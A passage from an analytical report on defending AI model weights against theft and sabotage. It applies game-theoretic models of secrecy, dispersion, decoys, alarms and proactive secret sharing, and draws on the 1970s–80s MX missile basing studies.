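This works only because the developer loses little if an attack on the minor site succeeds. If both sites hold a copy of the weights, a thief can steal the whole model from either one. A thief who wants only the model has no reason to prefer one copy to the other, so most of the uncertainty in the game disappears. The developer should then strengthen the weakest site first. A decoy that looks like a model server but holds nothing valuable is closer to the minor site in the example.

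### Public and secret allocations

In the model, the defender prefers the attacker to see how it has allocated its resources. The defender can always announce the allocation it would have chosen in secret, so disclosure leaves it no worse off, and it may find another allocation that steers the attacker toward less damaging targets. If attacking has a cost, visible protection can also deter the attacker altogether. The defender should spend more as that cost rises from a low level, but less once the cost is so high that an attack is already unlikely.

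"Public" here refers to the level of protection. Both sides know the locations throughout the game, so the result doesn't justify publishing the address of a hidden vault. The result also requires that defenses be finely divisible and that the attacker already know what each location is worth to the defender. Bier mentions air marshals as an exception to the first condition. An airline can't put a third of a marshal on every flight, and if there are too few marshals for every flight, concealing which flights have them helps. The second condition fails if a thief doesn't know which of ten ordinary warehouses contains the weights, and a conspicuous fence can then give away the location. Some hackers also prefer well-defended targets for the prestige, a motive the model excludes.

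### Central budgets and large numbers of sites

The defender in the model does better with centralized allocation, which means one decision maker, not one location. Bier compares a single defender of two identical locations with two separate defenders, each of whom cares only about its own location. No defender has a fixed budget. When one of the separate defenders adds protection, it pushes the attacker toward the other, who then adds protection too. Both locations end up safer than under a single defender, but at a cost that exceeds the benefit. The single defender avoids this race because it bears the deflected risk itself.

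A developer with replicas in ten countries could centralize in this sense by giving one office control of the whole security budget. Without such an office, those protecting the replicas might well spend too little rather than too much. Bier notes that computer security often protects other people too, which tempts everyone to leave the expense to someone else. A cloud company that hosts a replica would suffer only part of the damage from a theft, so it may spend too little on protecting the replica.

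Bier's summary also covers the effect of adding locations. Suppose each of n identical sites is worth 20 to the defender, and spending 1 on a site cuts an attacker's chance of success there from 80 to 20 percent. Protecting every site reduces the expected loss by 0.6 × 20 = 12 for any n, because the attacker strikes only once. Protecting five sites costs 5, which is worthwhile, but protecting twenty costs 20, which is more than the reduction in expected loss. Protecting only some of the twenty mostly moves the attack to the others. In the model, a central defender with enough identical locations protects none of them. Spending is worthwhile only if the defender can focus it on a few targets that are especially likely to attract an attack.

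The result shows when protection is worthwhile for the owner, but it is easy to misread as support for having more sites. The model assumes that each location keeps its full value as the number of locations grows. This assumption fits replicas under threat of theft fairly well, since the tenth copy is as valuable to a thief as the first, and a developer with many copies may be unable to afford to protect them all. The assumption fails when a developer splits one large campus into ten small ones, because a strike on a small campus destroys only a tenth of the hardware.

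### When secrecy wins

Secrecy becomes more attractive when the defender knows something the attacker doesn't. Suppose one of two sites has a flaw, and an attack succeeds 60 percent of the time there and 20 percent of the time at the other. The attacker knows these figures but not which site has the flaw. If it has to guess, it succeeds 40 percent of the time on average.

The developer can now afford improvements that lower the attacker's chances by a total of 10 percentage points. If it openly spends everything on the flawed site, the attacker learns which site is flawed and succeeds 50 percent of the time, which is worse for the developer than making no repair. If it spends equally on both sites, the attacker's chances are 55 percent at the flawed site and 15 percent at the other. The attacker still has to guess between them, so its average chance falls to 35 percent. Spending everything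 on the flawed site in secret gives the same average.

*Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (Powell, 2007) analyzes this dilemma. Zhuang and colleagues describe an equilibrium Powell found in which the defender ignores differences in vulnerability when allocating resources, so that the attacker can't infer them from the allocation. They treat this as a form of secrecy.

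*Secrecy and Deception at Equilibrium, with Applications to Anti-Terrorism Resource Allocation* (Zhuang and Bier, 2011) models a first mover that can disclose its allocation truthfully, lie about it or say nothing. According to Zhuang and colleagues, truthful disclosure was always at least as good as secrecy in earlier one-period models without private information. With private information, secrecy or deception could be strictly better, because an attacker can mistake a weak defender for a strong one or a valuable target for a worthless one.

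The advantage lasts only while the attacker can't test the sites first, so secrecy helps most against a single strike without reconnaissance. In the two-site example, an attacker who can test both sites before committing will find the flaw and succeed 55 percent of the time, even after the developer has spread its improvements evenly.

Even then, the defender may gain by revealing part of what it knows. *Information Disclosure as a Means to Security* (Rabinovich, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) shows this with an invented nature reserve that has two pastures in the lowlands and two in the mountains. Two rhinos graze in the same area, one in each pasture. A ranger knows which area they are in and can guard one pasture. A poacher gains 2 from killing a rhino, loses 1 if caught, and loses 0.5 if she goes to an empty pasture. She can also stay at home.

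Suppose the rhinos are in the lowlands on 51 percent of days, and the ranger guards one of the two occupied pastures at random. Without further information, the poacher expects a tiny profit from a trip to the lowlands:

0.51 × (0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1) − 0.49 × 0.5 = 0.01.

The poacher therefore goes every day. On 2 percent of all days, the ranger could instead truthfully announce that the rhinos are in the lowlands, and say nothing on the other days. When the ranger says nothing, the two areas are equally likely, so the poacher's expected profit is zero and she has no reason to go. Rabinovich and colleagues prove that such disclosure can improve the defender's result by an arbitrarily large factor, provided the attacker knows and trusts the rule behind the announcements. In a zero-sum game, the defender can do no better than reveal nothing. The method works only if the attacker has something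 to lose from a failed attempt, and an intelligence agency working remotely may lose very little.

### Hiding the items themselves

In the games so far, the attacker has known where every site is. *Hide-and-Seek Game with Capacitated Locations and Imperfect Detection* (Bahamondes and Dahan, 2023) studies a game in which a hider places items in a set of possible locations and a seeker chooses which locations to inspect. Each location holds a limited number of items, and an inspection finds whatever is there with a certain probability, called the detection rate. The players move simultaneously, and the game is zero-sum because the hider wants as many items as possible to stay undetected and the seeker wants as few as possible. The main example is police searching warehouses for drugs, but a developer hiding replicas from spies would be in the hider's position.

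With one item and one inspection, both players choose each location with a probability inversely proportional to its detection rate. For three locations with detection rates of 100, 50 and 25 percent, the weights are 1, 2 and 4, so the probabilities are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. The seeker then has a 1 in 7 chance of finding the item wherever it is. If the hider always used the location with the 25 percent rate, that chance would rise to 1 in 4 once the seeker noticed the pattern.

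With more items and inspections, capacity starts to matter. In an example with six locations, seven items and three inspections, locations 1 and 2 can hold two items each. An inspection finds them one time in eight at location 1 and one time in four at location 2. The hider fills both and spreads the other three items at random over locations 3 to 6. The seeker always inspects location 2. It never inspects location 1, although it knows that location 1 is full, because an inspection there would find only a quarter of an item on average. It divides its other two inspections at random among locations 3 to 6 and finds 1.4 of the seven items on average.

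If the hider has ten items and the seeker has four inspections, the hider also fills location 3, which holds four items and has a detection rate of one in three. The seeker now always inspects location 3 and inspects location 2 only 24 percent of the time. If the seeker can inspect all six locations and the hider has only six items, the hider puts them all in the three locations with the lowest detection rates, and five inspections are enough for the seeker.

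Small, hard-to-search places are therefore worth filling even if the seeker knows about them, but the seeker will inspect a large store once it holds enough. This is a bigger problem for AI hardware than for replicas on disk.

However, the scoring suits replicas badly. Suppose a developer has five replicas and ten possible locations, each with room for all five, and a spy inspects one location and finds any replicas there. The developer can put all the replicas in one randomly chosen location or one in each of five. Both plans score the same because an average of 4.5 replicas stay undetected. But the spy has a 10 percent chance of stealing the model if the replicas are together and a 50 percent chance if they are apart. Spreading them out is better against a saboteur, who has a 10 percent chance of destroying all five if they are together and no chance if they are apart.

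### What a single hit costs

Most of these games measure only the value that the attacker destroys or the defender fails to save. That measure suits hardware better than replicas, because stealing one replica gives the attacker all the weights. A threshold split looks perfect in these games because the attacker stops after one site. Bier justifies that assumption by suggesting that an attack might exhaust the attacker's resources or lead to its capture. Neither is likely if the first break-in goes unnoticed.

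Bier and Gutfraind (2019), in *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience*, offer a measure that makes the difference between theft and destruction easy to see. They define the defensibility of a system as

(value after an attack with added defense − value after an attack without it) ÷ value before any attack.

In the simplest case, the value of the system is the sum of the values of its parts, protection never fails, and the attacker destroys one unprotected part. If the system consists of ten hardware sites of equal value, protecting nine does not reduce the loss, because the attacker destroys the tenth and the owner still loses 10 percent. Protecting the tenth as well raises defensibility from 0 to 0.1.

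If the value at stake is instead the developer's exclusive possession of the model, and each site holds a replica, a theft from any site destroys all of that value. Defensibility is again 0 with nine protected sites, but is 1 with all ten. A developer that can pay to protect only three sites could also reach 1 by keeping three replicas, whereas closing seven hardware sites would remove most of its computing capacity.

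## Attackers who probe before they strike

Secrecy helped the defender in some of the one-shot games because the attacker had to commit without testing anything. Probing first makes the attacker's choice easier because it can reveal where a hidden site is or which of several known sites is weakest.

Some probing is almost impossible to notice. *Adversarial Reconnaissance Mitigation and Modeling* (Roy, Sharmin and colleagues, 2023) surveys how hackers gather information about computer networks. In passive reconnaissance, the attacker only observes, for example by reading a company's website or recording network traffic. In active reconnaissance, the attacker sends something to the target, such as a request to every machine on a network, and studies the replies. Defenders can often detect such a scan, but they can rarely detect someone collecting public information, because job seekers and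 competitors read the same pages. Physical spying can also be passive or active. A satellite can photograph a site without leaving a trace there, but someone posing as an electrician may have to show a badge.

### One hidden site among twenty

Suppose a developer keeps its weights in one of 20 buildings, and the attacker considers each equally likely. An attacker who must strike without inspecting any of them first has a 5 percent chance of picking the right one. An attacker who can inspect the buildings one by one without anyone noticing always finds the weights, after about ten inspections on average, so concealment only delays this attacker.

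Now suppose each inspection of a wrong building has a 10 percent chance of raising an alarm that ends the search, perhaps because the police arrest the spies. The attacker strikes as soon as it finds the right building. If that building is number j on the attacker's list, the attacker first has to get through j − 1 fruitless inspections without an alarm, which happens with probability 0.9ʲ⁻¹. Every position on the list is equally likely, so the attacker's chance of success is

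(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁹) ÷ 20 = (1 − 0.9²⁰) ÷ (0.1 × 20) = 0.44, or 44 percent.

The developer can also move the weights after each fruitless inspection, to a building chosen at random from all 20. Earlier inspections then tell the attacker nothing. Each new one finds the weights 5 percent of the time. With probability 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, it finds nothing and raises no alarm, and the attacker tries again. The chance of success is

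0.05 × (1 + 0.855 + 0.855² + …) = 0.05 ÷ (1 − 0.855) = 0.34, or 34 percent.

The same formulas give the attacker's chance for other alarms (illustrative figures):

| Chance that a fruitless inspection raises the alarm | Weights stay in one building | Weights move after every inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 44% | 34% |
| 30% | 17% | 15% |
| 50% | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100% | 5% | 5% |

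An alarm protects the weights more than moving them does. Without an alarm, moving the weights doubles the average search to 20 inspections, but a patient attacker still finds them eventually. Weights that never move, protected by an alarm with a 30 percent chance of detecting each inspection, are safer than weights that move constantly with a 10 percent alarm. More hiding places also help. With 100 buildings and a 10 percent alarm, the attacker succeeds 10 percent of the time if the weights stay put and 9 percent if they move.

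### The weakest of several known sites

Dispersion has a different problem, because the attacker may know every address and still want to know where to break in. Suppose a developer keeps replicas at five sites, and an attack would succeed with probability 2, 2, 5, 20 and 40 percent respectively. An attacker who picks one at random succeeds with the average probability:

(2 + 2 + 5 + 20 + 40) ÷ 5 = 13.8, or about 14 percent.

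If the attacker can test all five sites first, it will choose the weakest and succeed 40 percent of the time, even if the other four are perfectly safe. Closing the two weakest sites would cut its chance to 5 percent, but having fewer replicas would also make loss of the weights more likely.

With a 3-of-5 split over the same sites, the attacker has to succeed at three of them. There are ten ways to choose three sites. Multiplying the three chances in each case and averaging the ten products gives 0.09 percent for an attacker who chooses at random. An attacker who has probed the sites picks the three weakest:

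0.05 × 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.004, or 0.4 percent.

Probing multiplies the attacker's chance of success by between four and five against the split, compared with about three against replicas. But a probing attacker's chance against the split is still only a hundredth of its chance against replicas. These figures assume that break-ins are independent and that the attacker gives up after one failure. If it can try all five sites even after failures, its chance is 56 percent against the replicas and 0.8 percent against the split.

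Alarms are less useful when there are only five sites to test. Suppose an attacker knows that theft from one of the five replica sites would succeed 40 percent of the time, but not which one, and each fruitless probe has a 10 percent chance of ending the operation. The attacker finds the weak site before being stopped with probability (1 − 0.9⁵) ÷ (0.1 × 5) = 0.82, so the overall chance of theft is 0.82 × 40 = 33 percent. The alarm therefore lowers the risk only from 40 to 33 percent, whereas it would more than halve the risk if the attacker had to find one hidden site among 20.

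### How much the attacker learns from each attempt

A failed attack can also be a probe. *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) uses this to explain why experts disagree about secrecy. *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004), Swire's mailing-list post about the article, contrasts the computer experts' slogan that there is no security through obscurity with the military's "loose lips sink ships." *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), on the Shostack + Friends Blog, calls the model semi-mathematical because Swire ranks its factors, such as how much an attacker learns from each attack (L), as high or low instead of giving them numbers.

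Soldiers who set off a hidden tripwire may not get another chance, but a hacker whose program runs into a hidden check loses a connection, works out what went wrong and tries again. After enough attempts, the hacker may know as much about the check as if the owner had published it. By this reasoning, secrecy should protect weights better against a missile strike than against repeated intrusions, even when both target the same building.

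In a reply to the post, the security specialist Aitel (2004) rejected what he took to be Swire's conclusion, that computer security and physical security do not necessarily differ. He pointed out that people know whether someone has stolen their chair today, but not whether someone has hacked them. This matters for hidden weights because the owner knows after a bombing that the attacker had the address, but after an unnoticed theft may go on relying on a secret that the thief already knows.

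Swire's follow-up article, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, treats security and competition as largely independent reasons to disclose or withhold information. An AI company may be hiding a data center's design from its rivals, so its reluctance to publish doesn't show that secrecy keeps out thieves.

Zhuang and colleagues analyzed secrecy in repeated games between an attacker and a defender, and they cite the probing of computer systems as one reason to study such games. In each period of their model, the defender pays either for short-term protection, such as patrols, or for capital, such as walls. In the main examples, patrols are twice as effective as new walls, but half the walls' effect carries over into the next period. The defender then announces its choice truthfully, lies about it or says nothing. The attacker decides whether to attack, and can learn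 from the result.

In one example, the attacker initially believes with 90 percent probability that the defender's patrols are ordinary, and otherwise that they are twice as good as that. The target is worth 20 to both sides. An attack succeeds a third of the time against ordinary patrols and a fifth of the time against good ones. Secrecy costs the defender 1 and lying costs 2, while the truth is free. The outcome over two periods depends on what an attack costs:

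- At a cost of 2, the attacker attacks whatever it hears, so the defender has no reason to hide anything. After a successful first attack the attacker is 93 percent sure that the patrols are ordinary, and after a failure 88 percent.
- At a cost of 4, a defender with good patrols pays for secrecy in the first period and one with ordinary patrols does not. The attacker therefore recognizes the strong defender by its silence and leaves it alone in the second period.
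- At a cost of 6, the weak defender imitates this silence a third of the time. The attacker always attacks a defender who discloses its patrols, and attacks a silent one 85 percent of the time.
- At a cost of 8, the attacker stays away and neither defender bothers with secrecy.

Secrecy at a cost of 4 signals strength because it is expensive, unlike hiding a vault. The examples of deception are closer to concealment. In them, patrols are unusually expensive for one type of defender, which builds walls and claims to have hired patrols. If the attacker learns at the start of each period what the defender did in the last one, the bluff works only once. If the attacker never finds out, the defender can keep bluffing. With an attack cost of 9, it bluffs in both periods of the example.

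Zhuang and colleagues found that defenders in their model used secrecy and deception only in a narrow range of cases, and note that real defenders use them far more often. They suspect the model assumes both sides are more rational than they are. Their search also skipped most strategies that involve chance, and including them would probably produce more secrecy. A developer's false claim that a building no longer holds any weights is worth little once a spy gets inside.

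### When it matters what the attacker knows

*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) compares attackers who learn different amounts from the same kind of reconnaissance. In its model, the attacker is already inside a computer network and moves from machine to machine toward a target. The defender returns at random times and places sensors on a limited number of machines. The attacker may know exactly where the sensors are, have a rough belief about their locations, or know nothing about them.

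In a small example, the attacker can take either of two short routes, through machine B or machine C, or a long route through D and E. The attacker has an 80 percent chance of finishing a short route before the defender returns and a 35 percent chance of finishing the long one. The defender has one sensor. An attacker that can see the sensor takes a short route that avoids it and succeeds 80 percent of the time. If the attacker can't see the sensor and it is equally likely to be on any of the four machines, a short route succeeds 0.75 × 80 = 60 percent of the time.

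A defender who chose between B and C by coin toss would do better still, because attacks would succeed 40 percent of the time on either short route and 35 percent on the long one. Kouam and Rass exclude random placement because they want to give network managers clear instructions, so their results may understate what a defender can gain from keeping sensors secret.

The method was also tested on maps of possible attacks against real systems. One was the MiR100, a mobile warehouse robot, where most routes to the targets pass through a few machines. The best sensor positions were the same whatever the attacker knew, and five sensors held the attacker's chance of success to 2.5 percent. In Unguard, a deliberately vulnerable practice network with four largely separate ways in, the best positions depended on what the attacker knew. Well-chosen positions reduced the attacker's chance of success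 from about 37.5 percent with one sensor to 9 percent with five. Five sensors that simply blocked the shortest routes left it at 27.5 percent.

The percentages assume that sensors never miss an intruder and that the defender learns nothing from earlier alarms. Still, the comparison suggests that hiding its defenses helps a developer more when there are more routes to the weights. If every request for the weights has to pass through one access-control system, strong monitoring there can work even against an attacker who knows about it. Replicas at five sites give the attacker more routes, so it gains more from knowing which route has the worst monitoring.

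### Hiding the design and hiding the address

Computer experts have long advised against relying on a secret design. In *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, Park and Park (2026) trace this advice to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. They also give what they describe as the first rigorous game-theoretic argument for it.

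The model has two kinds of hackers. Good-faith researchers report flaws so that the owner can fix them, and malicious hackers exploit or sell them. Each hacker chooses one system to examine. Examining an open system involves no effort or legal risk, but examining a closed one does, because its owner hides how it works or threatens to sue researchers. A hacker's chance of being the first to find a flaw depends on their own skill and on the number and skill of the others examining the same system. Malicious hackers usually gain more from finding a flaw than good-faith researchers do.

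Suppose a hacker has a 20 percent chance of being first to find a flaw in a crowded open system and a 60 percent chance in a less crowded closed one. Examining the closed system costs 3, and examining the open one costs nothing. A malicious hacker who would gain 10 from a flaw expects 0.2 × 10 = 2 from the open system and 0.6 × 10 − 3 = 3 from the closed one, and so chooses the closed one. A researcher who would gain 5 expects 0.2 × 5 = 1 from the open system and 0.6 × 5 − 3 = 0 from the closed one. The researcher would have reported a flaw in the closed system, but chooses the open one because secrecy makes the closed one too costly to examine.

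Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers, a closed system is more likely than an open one to have its flaws found first by a malicious hacker. They estimate that this takes between 6 and 4,303 hackers, depending on the conditions, when a fifth of them are malicious. The number is small when malicious hackers value finding a flaw about twice as much as researchers do, and large when both groups value it almost equally, skills vary widely and the closed system is hard to examine. Park and Park describe their estimates as very conservative, so the true numbers may be lower.

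The proof also requires that some researchers can examine open systems for free. If everyone faces even a small cost, the result may not hold for very large numbers of hackers, although Park and Park expect it to hold for realistic numbers. The model stops when someone finds a flaw, so it assumes that reports lead to repairs. Park and Park note that AI tools now find flaws faster than human developers can fix them.

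For a developer, this argument applies best to the software that guards the weights. Publishing the method for splitting a key or checking an employee's access lets outsiders find mistakes while the key itself stays secret. But this only helps if people look for mistakes, and a system built for one company may attract few researchers. A state that has already chosen its target also differs from the hackers in the model, who compare a target with easier ones.

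The case for openness does not extend to the address of a hidden site. An outsider who finds a software flaw can help the owner fix it for everyone, but once an outsider finds the site, the owner has to move to a new one. Publishing the address would therefore save attackers the search without making the site more secure. The developer can get some of the benefit of outside scrutiny by paying a trusted team to look for the site and keep its location secret.

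The reasoning about who searches partly carries over to hidden sites. A long search discourages casual thieves more than it discourages a state that badly wants the weights, so those who do find the site are likely to be the most dangerous attackers. In the simplest version of the theoretical model, a closed system can escape attention altogether if examining it costs more than half of what a malicious hacker would gain. That threshold is hard to reach for weights that cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to produce.

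A secret address is a poor substitute for a cryptographic key. Guessing which of 20 buildings holds the weights is about as hard as predicting four coin tosses, whereas guessing a 32-byte key is like predicting 256. The developer can also replace a key in seconds, but replacing a building can take months. It can still hide the address while publishing the design of its locks, so that a spy who finds the building has to get past locks that other people have tested.

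### The cost of alarms, decoys and relocation

Alarms help only if someone responds to them, and most may be false. Suppose each of the 20 buildings has a sensor that goes off for no reason on 1 percent of days. At least one sensor will then give a false alarm on about 18 percent of days (1 − 0.99²⁰). A developer that moved its weights on each of those days would move them about 66 times a year. Attackers could also set off alarms on purpose and watch which building a truck leaves. Ignoring most alarms avoids these problems but gives a real spy more time.

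A decoy can both attract attackers and detect them. Security teams use honeypots, which are machines that look valuable but have no real function. Since employees have no reason to use one, any visit is suspicious. This makes a decoy a better alarm than a sensor on a busy server. An AI developer could place fake weight files on its network in the same way.

Decoys can also make the attacker strike the wrong place. Suppose the 19 empty buildings contain decoys, each of which fools an inspection half the time, while the real site always looks real. An attacker who silently inspects every building once and strikes one that looks real succeeds 10 percent of the time. If the decoys fooled every inspection, the success rate would fall to 5 percent, the same as for a blind strike. But if a second inspection gives an independent result, the attacker can keep inspecting until only one building still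 looks real.

Decoys therefore need to withstand close study. Roy and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can recognize honeypots. A thief can find out whether a weight file is fake by running it, but may have set off an alarm by then. Physical decoys are even harder to make convincing, because an empty building needs plausible deliveries, guards and electricity use. The people who run the decoys may also learn which site is real, and one of them could sell that information.

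Moving the weights makes earlier probing worthless, but each move gives the attacker something new to observe. In the search among 20 buildings, moving the weights lowered the attacker's chance of success from 44 to 34 percent. If each move has a 3 percent chance of revealing the new location, the attacker wins a given round with probability 0.05 + 0.855 × 0.03 = 0.076, and the search continues with probability 0.855 × 0.97 = 0.829. The attacker's overall chance is then 0.076 ÷ (1 − 0.829), or about 44 percent, the same as if the weights had stayed in place. The calculation also assumes that the developer moves the weights after every inspection. Since a silent inspection gives no warning, the developer would have to move them at least as often as the attacker inspects a building.

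In computer networks, a program can move a target simply by changing a machine's address, an approach known as moving target defense. Roy and colleagues cite a claim that deception and movement cost the attacker more than the defender. That is plausible for addresses, and perhaps for a weight file on a drive, since moving it requires only a courier and a reliable way to erase the old copy. It is much less likely for large equipment, as American planners discovered when they wanted to shuttle MX missiles among shelters.

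### Renewing shares before the thief has enough

When a developer splits a key with a threshold scheme, the shares are much easier to change than a building. Shamir suggested replacing all the shares from time to time without changing the key, a practice cryptographers call proactive secret sharing.

The earlier 2-of-3 example shows how it works. The secret was 7, and three sites held the values 10, 2 and 5 from the line 7 + 3x, on a clock that wraps around at 11. To renew the shares, the owner adds a random line that is zero at x = 0, for example 4x. Its values at the three sites are 4, 8 and 1, so the shares become:

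- Site 1: 10 + 4 = 14, which becomes 3
- Site 2: 2 + 8 = 10
- Site 3: 5 + 1 = 6

These values lie on the line 7 + 7x, which still equals the secret at x = 0. The 10 from site 1 before the renewal and the 10 from site 2 after it are together consistent with every possible secret. A thief who stole both and drew a line through them would get a flat line and wrongly conclude that the secret is 10.

The sites can do this without assembling the key. Each site picks a random slope and sends the others their values on that line. Each then adds the values it received, along with its own, to its old share. If the three slopes are 1, 5 and 9, the total is 15, or 4 on the clock. Any site can work out the total slope by comparing its old and new shares, but the slope alone doesn't reveal the key. Each site must then erase its old share and the values it added, because a thief who found either could combine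 it with an old share stolen earlier from another site and rebuild the key.

More frequent renewal can greatly reduce the risk. If each site has a 10 percent yearly chance of a breach, yearly renewal of a 3-of-5 split cuts the ten-year risk of theft from 77 to 8.2 percent. Monthly renewal cuts it to 0.08 percent, because the thief must breach three sites in the same month and the monthly chance of a breach at each site is only about 0.87 percent.

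That result assumes that each renewal also removes the intruder. An attacker who stays inside a site can read the new share, and if intruders always stay, the ten-year risk goes back to 77 percent however often the owner renews. The owner therefore has to clean or replace the machines too, which costs far more than sending a few bytes. A thief can also use intercepted messages. If he has the old share 10 from site 1 and learns that the site added 4, he can work out the new share, 3.

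Renewal can even destroy the key if sites miss different renewals. In a 3-of-5 split, suppose two sites miss one renewal and two others miss the next, and every site that updates erases its old share. Two sites then hold shares from the original set, two from the first renewal and one from the second, so no set has the three shares needed to rebuild the key. Sites should therefore check that enough of the others have updated before they erase anything.

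Renewal works well with alarms because the owner can act on a suspicion without moving any weights. In the example of five unequal sites, an attacker who probed first had a 0.4 percent chance of breaking into the three weakest. If the owner has a 50 percent chance of noticing each break-in, and responds by removing the intruder and renewing the shares at once, there is a 25 percent chance that the first two break-ins both go unnoticed. The attacker's chance of collecting three matching shares then falls to about 0.1 percent.

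None of this helps once a thief has the key. Renewed shares rebuild the same key, so the stolen key still opens any encrypted copy the thief takes. The owner can re-encrypt the weights with a new key, but this does not protect a copy the thief has already taken.

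## The MX missile studies: hiding, spreading and hardening compared

In the late 1970s the US Air Force was developing a large nuclear missile, the MX, and had nowhere safe to put it. Its existing missiles stood in hardened underground silos, and the Soviet Union knew where they were. Two agencies that advised Congress studied the problem, and their work is a rare public comparison of hiding, spreading and hardening the same valuable asset.

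*MX Missile Basing* (1981), by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), analyzed eleven ways to base the missile, found five feasible, and compared those five on criteria such as survival, cost, technical risk and how long the missiles would stay usable after an attack. A narrower study, *The MX Missile and Multiple Protective Structure Basing* (Soule and Davison, 1979), estimated for the Congressional Budget Office how the cost of one option would change with the size of the Soviet arsenal.

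Hardening alone was no longer enough to protect missiles in silos. Thicker concrete had helped while Soviet missiles were inaccurate, but they were becoming accurate enough to destroy any fixed target whose location the Soviets knew. Soule and Davison reported that by the early to middle 1980s the Soviets would be able to destroy more than 90 percent of the 1,054 American silo missiles with about a third of their land-based missile warheads.

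### The shelter arithmetic

In 1979 the Carter administration decided to hide 200 MX missiles among 4,600 concrete shelters in Nevada and Utah. The shelters would stand about a mile apart, in 200 clusters of 23. In each cluster, a large truck would shuffle one missile and 22 decoys among the shelters. An attacker who didn't know where the missiles were would have to target all 4,600 shelters instead of 200, using 23 warheads for every missile.

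OTA assumed that each warhead had an 85 percent chance of destroying the shelter it was aimed at. The Air Force had sized the plan for an attack by roughly 3,000 warheads, which would destroy 0.85 × 3,000 = 2,550 shelters on average and leave 2,050 of the 4,600 standing, or 45 percent. If the attacker didn't know which shelters held missiles, about 89 of the 200 missiles would survive.

On the same assumption, the number of survivors depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker with more warheads than targets fires again at the same shelters.

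| Warheads aimed at the shelters | Survivors if the locations are secret | Survivors if the attacker knows which half of each cluster holds the missile | Survivors if the attacker knows every location |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 193 | 185 | 30 |
| 3,000 | 89 | 22 | 0 |
| 7,000 | 17 | fewer than 1 | 0 |

Keeping the missiles' locations secret helps most when the attacker has fewer warheads than there are shelters. With 7,000 warheads, the Soviets could have destroyed most of the force without knowing where any missile was.

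To compare systems of different sizes, OTA asked how many shelters the United States would need for 100 missiles to survive. At 23 shelters per missile, 100 survivors means 2,300 intact shelters, so

shelters needed = 2,300 + 0.85 × attacking warheads.

The formula holds as long as the attacker can't target every shelter. The planned 4,600 shelters were enough against 2,700 warheads. Projecting the Soviet build-up of the 1970s forward, OTA estimated that the Soviets could aim as many as 7,000 warheads at the MX by 1990 and 12,000 by 1995. The first figure would require about 8,250 shelters and 360 missiles, and the second would require 12,500 shelters and 550 missiles. These estimates were deliberately pessimistic, since the Soviets might have spent the money on protecting their own missiles instead. But *The MX Weapon System* (1981), an audit by the General Accounting Office, warned that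 4,600 shelters might be too few even if the Soviets kept to the limits of SALT II, an arms treaty that the United States had not ratified.

Building only part of the system would have achieved little, because almost all of the benefit came from shelters beyond the number the Soviets could destroy. Soule and Davison examined a version with 5,500 shelters and 310 missiles, each carrying ten warheads. In their base case, the Soviets had 5,928 warheads and used 1,488 on the remaining American silos, which left 4,440 for the shelters. About 3,700 of these would destroy their targets. A third of the shelters would survive, and with them about 100 missiles carrying 1,000 warheads. If the United States had stopped at 2,500 shelters, only about 150 American warheads would have survived.

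According to OTA, the government would have had to decide by 1983 or 1984 whether to build fast enough to meet the threat projected for 1990, before it had reliable intelligence about how many warheads the Soviets would have by then.

### Preserving location uncertainty

The Air Force called the effort to hide the missiles "preservation of location uncertainty." A missile in its launcher weighed 250 tons, contained a lot of metal and carried nuclear warheads, any of which could give it away. The crews therefore had to make 4,400 decoy shelters indistinguishable from the 200 real ones. OTA listed the main physical signs of a missile and some possible ways to disguise them.

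| What a spy or sensor could detect | Possible disguise |
|---|---|
| Weight, through ground vibrations, a slight tilt of the ground or a change in gravity nearby | A decoy as heavy as the missile and launcher |
| Heat from electrical equipment | Insulation, and dummy equipment that uses the same power in the other shelters |
| Magnetic effects of the launcher's metal | Magnetic metal in the decoy, similar in amount and arrangement |
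| Gamma rays and neutrons from the warheads | Shielding |
| Traces of fuel, coolant and other chemicals in the air | Imitation fumes |
| Sounds of fans and of a missile being unloaded | Recordings played at other shelters |

Some of these signs were much harder to detect from a distance. The magnetic signal falls with the cube of the distance, so it is more than a million times stronger at 100 feet than at two miles. But the plan fenced off only 2.5 acres around each shelter and left the land between shelters open to the public. Keeping people farther away would have meant closing most of the deployment area, which OTA thought might be infeasible.

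Crews' behavior could also reveal where a missile was, so they would have to do the same work, in the same time and with the same equipment, at every shelter. In the version Soule and Davison studied, repair crews would visit empty shelters and pretend to fix something. All the disguises together added more than $900 million to that version's cost.

The truck was the weakest point, because it carried either a missile or a decoy along open roads. OTA gave the example of a sensor hidden in the middle of a cluster whose shelters stand in a line. If the sensor could tell a missile from a decoy as the truck passed, it would reveal which half of the cluster held the missile. If this happened in every cluster, the number of missiles surviving an attack by 3,000 warheads would fall from 89 to 22, as the third column of the table of survivors shows.

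A leak confined to a few clusters would do less damage. If the Soviets learned the exact location of 20 of the 200 missiles, they could aim two warheads at each and ignore the other 440 shelters in those clusters. Their remaining 2,960 warheads would cover a larger share of the shelters in the other 180 clusters, and about 71 missiles would survive instead of 89. This fits OTA's judgment that losing the secret for a few missiles would not seriously threaten the whole force.

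OTA could not say whether the concealment would work. It knew of no physical law that made it impossible, but a single overlooked sign could expose every missile, and the United States might never learn that the Soviets had found one. The Soviets would have had doubts too, since an attack based on a mistaken theory about the decoys could leave them facing most of the missiles. The Air Force planned full-scale tests for 1982 and 1983, but President Reagan abandoned the shelter plan in October 1981. The arithmetic is therefore much better evidence than the plan for concealment, which nobody tried against real spies.

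The planners wanted to hide where the missiles were without hiding how many there were. Each shelter would have two removable plugs in its roof, so that the Soviets could look inside by satellite and confirm that the United States was keeping to an arms treaty. GAO doubted that the plugs were necessary, because the Soviets could count the missiles as they left the assembly area.

### Submarines, aircraft and silos

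OTA sized the main alternatives to preserve about as many missiles as the original shelter plan. Their costs, in 1980 dollars, cover construction and operation to about the year 2000.

| Option | What would protect the missiles | How the protection could fail | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,600 shelters | The attacker doesn't know which shelters hold missiles | The locations leak, or the attacker has too many warheads | $43 billion |
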